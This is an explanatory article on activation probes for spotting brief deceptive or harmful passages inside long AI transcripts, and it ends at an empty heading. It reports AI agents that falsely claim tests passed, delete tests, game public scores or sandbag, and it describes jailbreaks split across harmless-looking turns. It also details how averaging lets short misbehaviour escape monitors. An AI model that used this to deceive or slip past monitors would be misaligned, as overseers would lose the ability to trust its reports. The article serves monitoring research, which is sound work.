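# Finding brief harmful or deceptive segments in long transcripts from model activations

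## Transcripts, activations and probes

While a large language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and returns a score for some property a developer cares about, such as whether the model is lying to its user or whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. AI companies already run probes on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic ran over conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Google DeepMind has put probes against cyber misuse into versions of Gemini, drawing on the work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

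The probe monitors a transcript, the full record of a conversation or of an agent's run, including the user's request, the model's reasoning and replies, the commands it issues and their output. Transcripts can be very long. Some of the test prompts that Kramár and colleagues built average more than 900,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). The misbehaviour may fill only one sentence. The *positive segment* is the run of tokens in which it takes place, and the *positive fraction* is the share of the transcript's tokens that lie in such segments. Most of the difficulty with brief segments arises because a probe can score every token, but its operator needs one decision per transcript, and the people who train it usually know only that a transcript contains misbehaviour somewhere.

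### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first cuts a text into tokens and looks up a starting vector, a list of numbers, for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the usual design, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, the model turns the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token's vector by itself. Both add their output to the vector they receive and leave the old contents in the sum. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the update in two steps, leaving out some normalisation:

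x_mid = x + A(x)

x_next = x_mid + F(x_mid)

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, A is the attention block and F is the feed-forward block. Researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*. For probes, an *activation* is the residual stream vector at one layer for one token.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 80 layers. Each token's activation vector at that layer has 8,192 numbers, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens yields about 82 million numbers from that layer alone.

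Because of attention, an activation holds more than the identity of its own token. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues stress that each activation already contains information from earlier tokens, in compressed and filtered form. The word "passed" in "all tests passed" can therefore have different activations after a log full of failures and after a clean log, and a probe may be able to tell them apart. An activation depends only on the text up to and including its token, so a developer can compute scores while the model is still writing.

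### What a linear probe computes

The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w·x + b

The result s is the *token score*. The vector w has as many entries as the activation, and one can picture it as a direction in space, with s measuring how far the activation lies along it. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score to a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 4 becomes about 0.98.

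Training means choosing w and b. Logistic regression, the standard method, takes examples with labels y (1 for bad, 0 for ordinary) and looks for the values that make the average of this loss as small as possible:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A score of 4 gives a loss of about 0.02 if the label is 1 and about 4.02 if the label is 0, so confident mistakes dominate the loss. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the language model's. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study of probes for lying and sabotage, defines the linear probe in the same way, as logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer and one token.

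A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses the property in its own computation, an inference Zhang and colleagues warn against. Decodability may be enough for monitoring if the pattern the probe has learned occurs with the behaviour, but the two don't always occur together. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe to detect high-stakes conversations, and it flagged a message from someone who had gone out through the emergency exit doors to fetch a food delivery. When they removed the word "emergency", the probe classed the message as low-stakes.

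### Transform, score, pool

Nearly all methods for turning a transcript's activations into a verdict go through the same stages, which Kramár and colleagues show in a diagram. First, the method transforms each token's activation. A plain linear probe skips this step, while more elaborate probes pass the activation through a small neural network or join activations from several layers. Next, the method scores each transformed activation, usually with a weighted sum like the one above. Finally, a *pooling rule*, such as the mean or the maximum, combines the token scores into one *transcript score*. If this score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

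For example, *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector meant to catch coding agents that cheat by deleting or rewriting a failing test instead of repairing their code. For each token the agent generates in its final turn, one version of the detector joins the activations from layers 18 and 24, normalises the result (transform), and computes one weighted sum (score). It then averages the eight highest scores (pool).

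Some authors describe the stages in a different order. Sarfati and colleagues define a probe as a pooling function followed by a readout, so that they combine the activations first and score afterwards. With a linear score and the mean as pooling rule, the order makes no difference, since for n tokens

(1/n) Σ (w·x_j + b) = w·[(1/n) Σ x_j] + b

Averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. The maximum score can't be computed from the average activation, because it depends on the single highest-scoring token and averaging removes the information about which token that is.

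### Why probes, and why whole-transcript labels

The main advantage of probes is that they need little extra computation. The model already produces its activations when it runs, so a probe adds only its own operations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter Gemma as a separate monitor takes about 8 billion. For Llama 3.3 70B, McKenzie and colleagues give figures of 8,192 operations per token for a mean-pooled probe and 1.4 × 10¹¹ for running the same model again as a judge. Jiang and colleagues measured 8 milliseconds of overhead for their most accurate detector.

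A probe saves less computation when it needs text that the model would not otherwise have processed. To monitor agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues insert a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", supply a yes or no answer, and take the activations there. The model has to process these extra tokens, but they are few compared with the tokens another model would process to read the full transcript.

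A monitor that uses little compute can check all traffic and pass the uncertain cases to one that uses more. In Anthropic's trial, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%.

A probe that scores tokens would ideally be trained on labelled tokens, but hardly anyone has them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of safety classifiers, says that collecting token-level annotations is a main obstacle to training such detectors. Developers instead have *transcript labels*, each a single yes or no for a whole transcript. Cunningham and colleagues train on labels for entire exchanges. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, each labelled for whether it contains a statement that the model believes to be false. Jiang and colleagues' 173,561 coding runs also have one label each. The language model GPT-5.4 labelled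 136,900 of them from evidence such as the final files, a comparison of the old and new tests, and the test results. A rule labelled the other 36,661 negative because they had failed the visible tests and had not changed the test file.

People and automatic judges tend to label a whole run because they have to read all of it anyway, and a single verdict is the easiest thing to record. Whether "all tests passed" is a lie, for example, depends on a log that may be thousands of tokens earlier. It is also unclear whether a deception begins at the false word, at the start of the sentence, or at the point in the reasoning where the model settled on it. The evaluation group METR had people review agent runs by hand for its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which labels transcripts for behaviours such as reward hacking (gaming the score) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).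 *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses language models to apply written rubrics to coding-agent runs, and the researchers spot-check the results.

Finer labels exist, mostly for testing. For their agent experiments, Hollinsworth and colleagues had a language model label each step of a run as serving either the user's task or a hidden one. But a step includes reasoning, a command and the command's output, so it may still contain many tokens. *ADTGuard* (2026) points out that when training offers only transcript labels, they don't match the token-level predictions the probe has to make. Statisticians call this multiple-instance learning, which means learning from labels on groups whose individual members are unlabeled.

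### Counting the errors

Suppose a test set has 100 bad transcripts and 1,000 ordinary ones, and at some threshold the detector flags 80 of the bad ones and 30 of the ordinary ones. The *true-positive rate* is the share of bad transcripts that it flags, here 80%. The *false-negative rate* is the share of bad transcripts that it misses, here 20%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of ordinary transcripts that it flags, here 3%. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate, but usually lowers the true-positive rate too.

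The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds to it, and the developer has to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. In choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on everyday requests ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are very rare in real traffic. The false-positive rate also depends on which benign examples are used to measure it. On short prompts, their preferred probe missed 8.58% of attacks. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of benign prompts unrelated to cybersecurity, but 6.71% of benign prompts that resembled attacks.

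Researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold by reporting the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives a simpler interpretation of the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three bad transcripts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four ordinary ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad transcript scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

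The ranked items can be single steps rather than transcripts, as in the agent results of Hollinsworth and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues instead compare runs on the same programming problem, so a detector cannot score better by recognising which problems invite cheating. The two figures are therefore not comparable.

A detector can also have a high AUROC and still be useless. In the earlier example of 100 bad and 1,000 ordinary transcripts, if 50 ordinary ones outscore every bad one and the other 950 score below them all, the AUROC is 0.95. But an operator who can tolerate only 10 false alarms would have to set the threshold too high to catch any bad transcripts. Many papers therefore also report the *true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate*, which is the share of bad transcripts that score above a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Even 1% is high for a large service, where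 a million ordinary transcripts would produce 10,000 false alarms. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on new data, but at a 1% false-positive rate their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

### A running example

The effect of a transcript's length is easiest to follow on one worked case. All of its numbers are invented.

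Suppose a coding agent is repairing a payment program. Its transcript is 10,000 tokens long and consists almost entirely of honest work, such as opening files, editing them and running commands. Midway through, the agent writes a 40-token progress report telling the user that the full test suite has passed, although it never ran the suite. Those 40 tokens are the positive segment, and the positive fraction is 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

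A linear probe scores every token. Scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary tokens, and mean 4 on tokens in the false report. The probe is good enough that someone who knew where the report was could easily see its higher scores.

Among transcripts that contain no misbehaviour, the average token score varies from one transcript to the next with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the scores of 10,000 tokens varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. But tokens in the same transcript share a subject, a programming language and a style of writing, and any of these can raise or lower all the scores in a transcript together.

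## What a transcript label says about its tokens

Suppose a reviewer correctly labels the payment-program transcript as deceptive. The person training the probe then has 10,000 activations but only one label. Even if the false report is a single unbroken run of tokens, it could begin and end in about 50 million different ways, and the label is equally consistent with all of them. To learn anything about individual tokens, the trainer has to assume a rule relating a transcript's label to the unseen labels of its tokens.

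### The standard assumption

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997) named the problem in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*. They imagine a locksmith who must work out what shape of key opens a supply room. Each employee hands over a key chain with one working key but doesn't say which key it is, and the locksmith can't try any of them in the door. Their application was drug design. A molecule changes shape as its bonds rotate, and it binds to a target if one of its shapes fits. The chemist observes that the molecule is active, but not which shape was responsible. Dietterich and colleagues tried to predict which molecules people would describe as musky. Algorithms that ignored the ambiguity did very poorly, while one that tried to identify the responsible shapes was right 89% of the time.

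In the vocabulary of the field, the key chain is a *bag* and the keys are its *instances*. For a probe, the transcript is the bag and the activations of its tokens are the instances. Let Y be the transcript label and y_j the hidden label of token j, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The *standard multiple-instance assumption* is then

Y = 1 if and only if y_j = 1 for at least one token j,

which is the same as Y = max(y_1, …, y_n).

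This makes a negative label much more informative than a positive one. A negative label on a 10,000-token transcript implies that every token is negative, so one judgement gives the trainer 10,000 token labels. A positive label guarantees only that at least one token is positive, without showing which or how many. A detector that finds just one of the 40 false tokens still classifies the transcript correctly, even if it also marks fifty honest ones. On a negative transcript, marking a single token makes the classification wrong. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) point out in *Multiple Instance Learning* that a classifier which gets 1% of the instances wrong in every negative bag gets every negative bag wrong.

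Researchers have applied the assumption to language models with little change. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, treat an answer as a bag of tokens, with a few positive tokens if the answer is wrong and none if it is right. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes a method that uses outcome labels to learn which steps in a chain of reasoning are faulty. The assumption can fail for reasoning steps, because a model can make a mistake, notice it and still reach the right answer, which puts a positive step in a negative bag. Foulds and Frank (2010), in *A review of multi-instance learning assumptions*, warn more generally that the assumption suits drug activity but need not hold elsewhere.

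### Bags with few positives

The simplest way to train on bags is to copy each bag's label to all its instances. In the running example this would give 9,960 of the 10,000 tokens the wrong label. Bunescu and Mooney (2007), in *Multiple Instance Learning for Sparse Positive Bags*, looked for something better when positive bags contain very few positives. They used support vector machines, classifiers that try to score positives at +1 or above and negatives at −1 or below. An existing method required the average score in a positive bag to reach +1, as though every instance in it were positive. Bunescu and Mooney asked what the average would be if one instance scored +1 and the other n − 1 scored −1:

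[1 − (n − 1)] / n = (2 − n) / n

Bunescu and Mooney set the minimum average score for a positive bag at the average it would have if one instance scored 1 and the rest scored −1. This minimum is −0.8 for a bag of 10 instances. If a transcript is treated as a bag of tokens, the minimum for 10,000 tokens is −0.9998, while a transcript with no positive tokens would average −1. The longer a positive transcript is, the less its label constrains the probe, and Bunescu and Mooney remark that small positive bags are more informative than large ones. The larger of the two musk datasets in their experiments has about 60 instances per bag.

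A bag can also satisfy the minimum without containing any positive instance, for example if every score is −0.1. Bunescu and Mooney therefore tried an additional constraint that pushes the score of every instance in a positive bag well away from zero, in either direction. They tested the methods on the extreme case of exactly one positive instance in each positive bag, using bags built from medical abstracts about protein interactions. Copying labels gave an AUROC of 0.57. The new minimum gave 0.87, the same as the older averaging method, and the additional constraint raised this to 0.92. With about half as many bags, these figures fell to 0.46, 0.54 and 0.73.

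However, the additional constraint made results worse on six of the seven other datasets. Bunescu and Mooney suspect that in real data the negative instances in positive bags differ in kind from those in negative bags, whereas they had drawn both from the same pool for the protein data. The same thing probably happens with agents. A run that ends in a false report may come from a harder task, with more failed attempts and error messages, so that even its honest tokens differ from those of an ordinary run. A probe can then fit the transcript labels by detecting repeated failed debugging, without learning anything about lying.

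### Harm that no single passage contains

The standard assumption requires at least one passage to be positive by itself, but some misuse is deliberately spread out so that no single passage is positive. The dataset in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) includes conversations that split a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions, asked in different turns, about ingredients, synthesis conditions and purification. Another 4,986 conversations begin on a harmless topic and drift toward harmful requests over 6 to 34 turns. The rating scale in *TRACE* (2026) has a separate level for conversations whose overall direction is harmful even though a helpful answer to the current turn would contain nothing harmful. A harmful conversation may not even include a request. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and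 colleagues (2025) discuss chatbots that gradually deepen a child's distress through repeated emotional reinforcement, without any openly toxic message.

Foulds and Frank collect the alternatives that statisticians have proposed for such cases, and explain several by imagining different locks on the door. Let N_c be the number of instances in the bag that have some feature c.

Under the *presence-based* assumption, a bag is positive if it contains at least one instance of every required feature (N_c ≥ 1). For example, a photograph of a beach has to contain both sand and water, since sand alone could be a desert and water alone the open sea. A looser version requires any r out of k features. The *threshold-based* assumption requires a minimum number of instances of each feature (N_c ≥ t_c), and the *count-based* assumption adds a maximum. Under the *collective* assumption, all instances contribute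 equally to the label. Carbonneau and colleagues use "collective" more broadly, for any rule under which the label depends on more than one instance, and give the example of a traffic jam, which takes many cars.

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to recognise elements such as "making a threat" in each token's activations, then applies rules that combine them. Its phishing rule fires if the model is creating content for a user and the conversation also contains a suspicious instruction, such as to click on something or give personal information. The two can occur at different points because the rule usually covers the whole conversation. The rule is nearly the same as the presence-based assumption. But people write the rules, and the classifier learns each element from short texts made for the purpose, so *GAVEL* avoids learning from transcript labels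 and doesn't show how to do it.

Threshold-like assumptions are often vaguer. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) calls a response harmful when a "sufficient number" of its tokens show harmful signals, but gives no number. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe meant to raise an alarm only when several pieces of evidence agree. It averages token scores over 16-token windows, then averages the eight highest window scores. But neighbouring windows overlap, and eight of them fit into 23 tokens, so one sustained passage, such as the 40-token false report, can satisfy the rule without evidence from separate places.

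Relaxing the standard assumption makes negative transcripts less informative. If a transcript needs three positive tokens to count as positive, a negative one may contain two. If it needs two features, a negative one may contain any amount of one as long as the other is absent. Under the collective assumption, nothing can be inferred about any particular token from a negative label, so the trainer loses the 10,000 reliable token labels that made negative transcripts useful.

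### Activations that carry earlier text

All of these rules treat the instances as separate. *SafeMIL* (2025) states the usual assumption that the instances in a bag are independent and unordered, but activations have an order and depend on one another. Neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, so forty high scores in a row are much weaker evidence than forty independent ones would be. Niu and colleagues add a term to their training loss that penalises sudden jumps between neighbouring scores.

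Dependence can also help. Carbonneau and colleagues mention that, in a video, someone taking a package is hard to tell from someone leaving one unless the order of the frames is known. Similarly, an agent that runs the tests and then reports success is hard to tell from one that reports success and then runs them. A probe may still distinguish the two because the activation on "passed" contains information about the earlier text. A single activation late in a conversation may likewise reflect a pattern that no single message shows. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) provides some support for this. Harmful and harmless conversations were easiest to separate using activations computed over the full accumulated conversation, and removing the history generally made them harder to separate. They were also easier to separate in middle and late turns, though this could be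 because the later messages are more explicit.

An attack split into pieces can therefore violate the standard assumption in its text but satisfy it in the model's activations, provided the model has connected the pieces. Whether it has must be tested, and the result may differ between an obvious escalation and three chemistry questions asked fifty turns apart.

The same flow of information makes the evidence harder to locate. Once the agent has written its false report, later tokens can carry traces of it, and a probe may score the closing pleasantries higher than the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues exploit this by inserting questions after tool calls. Earlier tokens, however, can't carry information from later ones. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give the example "The city of Riga is in Latvia", which is neither true nor false until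 its last word. Their training method therefore allows positive tokens only in the final part of a statement. They also object to the common practice of reading only the last token, because it assumes that the model carries the signal to the end. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a variant of their method that allows positives only in the last two positions. That may be reasonable for single statements of at most 64 tokens, but in a long transcript nobody knows in advance where the statement ends.

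### Three meanings of "positive"

The tokens a perfect annotator would mark also depend on whether "positive" refers to harmful words, a false statement or the decision behind it.

If "positive" refers to harmful words, the annotator has to decide whose words count. Li and Zhan label only what the model produces, so a dangerous request followed by a refusal or a warning is a safe example. Vocabulary is also a poor guide to harm. He and colleagues find that probes raise false alarms on biology experts' ordinary discussions, which contain many of the same terms as harmful requests. If those terms were the positive instances, negative transcripts would be full of them, violating the standard assumption that negative transcripts contain no positive instances. The assumption can hold only if "positive" means a harmful use of a term, and the activation has to reflect the difference between harmful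 and harmless uses.

To label a false statement, an annotator needs to know what the model believes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". This is false, but a model that never came across Bissau in training has no belief about it, and its activations may show neither truth nor falsehood. The labels that Niu and colleagues use record whether an answer is correct, which suits hallucination detection, but a deception probe trained on such labels would learn to find errors, including honest ones. In the running example, the report is false because the agent never ran the test suite. That omission has no tokens of its own to label, and the report's 40 tokens are deceptive only because the test run is missing from the 5,000 or so before them.

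The decision to deceive, if there was a distinct one, may come much earlier than the deceptive statement and may never appear in words. The nearest thing to evidence is *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents small machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the public test score but fails on hidden data. Two language-model judges both labeled 681 runs as reward hacking, and a third model classified what the agents had written in those runs. In 42.7% of them, the agent had identified the shortcut and presented it as a success, and in 16.6% it had questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway. Many agents therefore wrote about the problem, but these figures don't show when an agent settled on the shortcut or whether that decision was detectable in its activations.

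The payment program's transcript label fits all of these readings equally well, and a probe trained on such labels will learn whichever one is easiest to distinguish from ordinary text.

### Misbehaviour that fills much of a run

The running example has a positive fraction of 0.4%, but some misbehaviour takes up much more of a transcript. Prasad and colleagues measured how much of each run the two judges cited as evidence. In the 679 of 681 runs where they could measure this, the cited steps covered a median of 31.2% of the run, with an interquartile range of 15.3% to 56.4%. In 409 cases where at least one judge considered the exploit directly visible in the finished code, the quoted lines made up a median of only 8.7% of the program.

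In one of the three tasks, the features are random noise and the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent can beat 50% only by luck. An agent can still raise its public score by trying many models and keeping whichever happens to fit. The instructions encourage repeated scoring, and each attempt may be proper on its own. In all 41 agreed cases of reward hacking on this task, the evidence came from the course of the run rather than from exploits directly visible in the code, and the cited steps covered a median of 52.3% of the run.

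The coverage figures describe where judges pointed when asked for evidence, which is different from the positive fraction in several ways. They count steps, and a step that prints a long log has many more tokens than one that changes a line. A judge may cite honest steps to explain the context, or cite two examples of a behaviour that occurred twenty times. The judges also saw the hidden-data scores, which no monitor would have during a real run. And the figures cover only runs that both judges condemned, on tasks built around a shortcut. Prasad and colleagues themselves caution that the numbers don't give the probability that a human monitor would notice the exploit. (Their labels also concern only the submitted solution, so a run in which the agent tried a shortcut and dropped it can count as negative.)

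The 31.2% figure is only a rough indication, but if that share of tokens were positive, copying the transcript label to every token would be wrong for about 69% of them, compared with 99.6% if only 0.4% were positive. When positives are more common, methods designed for rare positives can do worse than simple ones. On the larger musk dataset, where Bunescu and Mooney expected positives to be less rare, averaging reached an AUROC of 0.91, while their method requiring at least one positive per bag reached only 0.81. They also offer a version in which the trainer sets the expected share of positives. Carbonneau and colleagues object that this assumes the same share in every bag. The BAITBENCH runs suggest that this assumption can fail badly, because their upper quartile of coverage is almost four times the lower one.

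### Which assumption fits which misbehaviour

The standard assumption suits isolated acts, such as a false claim about a test run, a deleted test, or one harmful request in a long and otherwise harmless conversation. One such act makes the transcript positive, and a negative transcript should contain none. The trainer can therefore use every token of the negative transcripts as a negative example, as long as the reviewers rarely missed such acts.

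The presence-based assumption, or its r-out-of-k version, better fits a dangerous request split into harmless questions, because the answers about ingredients and purification are harmful only in combination. The standard assumption may still work if the model's activations represent the combined purpose. Repeated tuning against a public test score needs a threshold, since one evaluation is legitimate but a hundred may not be. In the BAITBENCH runs, the number of experiments an agent had marked as worth keeping distinguished reward hacking from other runs on comparable tasks with an AUROC of 0.76, although the judges could also see those records. Slow emotional escalation best fits the collective assumption, although the order of the messages matters and a plain average ignores it.

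Foulds and Frank show that the standard assumption is a special case of the presence-based one, which is a special case of the threshold-based one, so in theory one could always choose the more general rule. But a learner still has to find the right thresholds from its labels, which often mix different kinds of harm. The jailbreak dataset with the split-up chemistry questions also contains conversations with one adversarial turn placed late among benign ones. A detector will miss these conversations if it requires three suspicious turns, and will miss the chemistry questions if it requires a single openly harmful turn.

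## Averages and final tokens: how a brief segment gets lost

The simplest pooling rule averages the token scores. Every token counts equally, so the more honest tokens a transcript contains, the less the 40 tokens of a false report affect the average.

### How the average shrinks the evidence

Suppose k of a transcript's n tokens lie in positive segments. Ordinary tokens score μ₀ on average and positive tokens score μ₁. The expected mean score is then

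[(n − k)μ₀ + kμ₁] / n = μ₀ + (k/n)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The segment raises the transcript's mean score by the gap between the average scores of positive and negative tokens, multiplied by the positive fraction. This weakening of the segment's signal by averaging is called *dilution*. In the running example, the gap is 4 and the positive fraction is 40/10,000, so the false report raises the mean by 0.016. The mean scores of ordinary transcripts have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is more than twelve times as large.

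The table gives the result for the same 40-token report in transcripts of different lengths, assuming that transcript scores follow a bell curve and their standard deviation stays at 0.2.

| Tokens in transcript | Rise in mean score | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.8 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.52 | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | 0.50 | 1.0% |

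On 10,000-token transcripts, the detector does barely better than flagging transcripts at random, even though the probe distinguishes individual tokens very well. If scores inside the report are as spread out as scores elsewhere, a token from the report scores higher than an ordinary token more than 99% of the time.

One might hope that a longer transcript would also give a steadier average. If token scores varied independently, the standard deviation of the mean would be 1/√n, and the report would stand out by

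(k/n)(μ₁ − μ₀) / (1/√n) = k(μ₁ − μ₀)/√n

standard deviations. That is 1.6 at 10,000 tokens, enough for an AUROC of 0.87. Even here the evidence weakens as the transcript grows, but only with the square root of its length. But all the tokens in a transcript share the variation of 0.2, so extra length doesn't average it away, and the evidence weakens in proportion to the length itself.

The formula also assumes that honest tokens score the same in deceptive transcripts as in ordinary ones. If agents lie more often after difficult debugging, and debugging raises token scores by 0.02, that increase shifts the mean more than the lie does.

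### When averaging is the better rule

Dilution depends on the fraction of tokens that are positive, so it does little harm when misbehaviour fills much of the text. In BAITBENCH, the median share of a run that judges cited as evidence was 31.2%. If that share of tokens were positive, the running example's gap of 4 would raise the mean by about 1.25, or six standard deviations, at any length. Dilution can also be small in short replies, where a one-sentence lie may be most of the text.

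Averaging also helps when individual token scores are noisy. If every token in a 100-token deceptive reply scores 0.5 higher than usual, with a standard deviation of 1, scoring the reply from one token gives an AUROC of 0.64. Using the mean of all 100 gives about 0.94, even with the shared variation of 0.2, because most of the token-level noise cancels out.

There is a theoretical case for the mean as well. Suppose that token scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and that deception raises the expected score of every token from 0 to Δ. The logarithm of how much likelier the observed scores are under deception than under honesty is

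Δ Σ s_j − nΔ²/2

For a given length, this depends only on the sum of the scores, so no other pooling rule can do better than the mean. The argument fails when only some tokens are affected, and a brief segment in a long transcript is an extreme case.

### A deception probe that averages

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports strong results from averaging. Its main training set pairs simple factual statements with two instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The researchers supply the statements themselves, so the text is the same under both instructions. They then train a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction came before the text. They leave out the last five tokens, so the training data may include "The blue whale is the" but not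 the word that would make the sentence true or false.

Each remaining token gets the label of its instruction, honest or deceptive. This is reasonable here because the instruction applies to the whole response. A new response's score is the average of the probe's scores on its tokens.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probes on Llama 3.3 70B in settings where it conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold set for 1% false positives on chat unrelated to deception, the probes flagged 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

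A summary of the same work, Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), lists several kinds of failure. Sometimes the individual token scores looked reasonable but their mean gave the wrong answer. The probe also fired on some honest confessions of earlier deception, and on other honest responses for no apparent reason. It fired far less on ordinary chat, so Apollo Research suspected that it partly detects text *about* deception. If so, the 1% false-positive rate may understate how often the probe flags honest replies in conversations that involve lying.

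In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to reproduce the results and found that the released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the calibration responses. But the detector compares that threshold with a response's mean score. When they calibrated on mean scores instead, the share of deceptive responses caught in one test set, Roleplaying, fell from 96% to 73.2%.

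It is surprising that the original threshold was too lenient, because single tokens usually vary more than averages, which should make a threshold based on them too strict. Differences in reply length may explain this. A 500-token reply contributes a hundred times as many scores as a 5-token reply when tokens are pooled, but each contributes only one score when the threshold is based on means. The means of very short replies are also noisy, and a few high ones could push the threshold up. Whatever the cause, a threshold for averages has to be set using averages, preferably over texts as long as those the detector will monitor.

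### What later tests found

Similar probes have done much worse on other kinds of lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used the same method on Gemma 2 9B and found an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. The probe reached 0.984 on a game in which the model is told to convince someone of a falsehood, but only 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know.

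In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on single tokens and applied them to averaged activations from Mistral Small 3.1 24B. Their logistic-regression probe had an average AUROC of 0.47 over four datasets and two layers. Its lowest score was 0.13, at the deeper layer on the dataset where the model denies having dangerous knowledge, so there it usually rated honest responses as more deceptive than lies.

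Cooney and colleagues compared prompted lies with lies they had trained models to tell about hidden behaviours. The averaging probe's median balanced accuracy (the mean of the true-positive and true-negative rates, where guessing gets 0.5) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the loss came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores.

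Dilution probably explains little of this, because these tests score single replies, not transcripts of thousands of tokens. Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on 80% of each test dataset and tested them on the rest. Those probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the information needed to separate the responses was available, but a probe trained on simple facts had learned a direction that didn't carry over. A better pooling rule won't fix that. Dilution is a separate problem that can make even a probe that transfers perfectly fail on a long transcript.

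### Changing which tokens enter the average

An experiment from September 2026 shows how much the choice of tokens can matter even in short replies. Its author trained probes on 287 role-playing responses and tested them on 912 multiple-choice responses, some of them deliberately wrong. One probe averaged activations over the whole response and another over the last four tokens. The author then replaced each test response with a fixed sentence, "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the original choice.

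After exploratory work on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the author settled on a procedure and then ran it on Llama 3.2 3B. The fixed sentence raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428 with whole-response averaging, but lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385 with the last four tokens. The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The difference was 0.395 after an error in how the code split some training responses was later corrected.

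Neither probe was useful on the rewritten responses, since both AUROCs were below 0.5. The template also removed the reasoning that had justified calling a response deceptive, so it changed much more than formatting. Knowing only which dataset a question came from was enough for an AUROC of 0.946, so the probes may not have been detecting deception at all, though the same pattern appeared within each dataset. On Gemma, the template barely affected the whole-response result. The experiment does show that the same edit to the same responses can seem to help or hurt a detector, depending on which tokens the detector averages.

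Natarajan and colleagues found a much smaller role for token selection. They trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and token selections. Token selection explained 0.6% of the variation in AUROC on Gemma 2 9B and 0.3% on Llama 3.3 70B, while the instruction explained about 71% on both. The findings are compatible because a factor's share of the variation depends on how widely the other factors vary, and the instructions ranged from white lies to forgery. Token selection may still matter a great deal when the format of the responses changes, even if it matters little on average.

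### The final token as a summary

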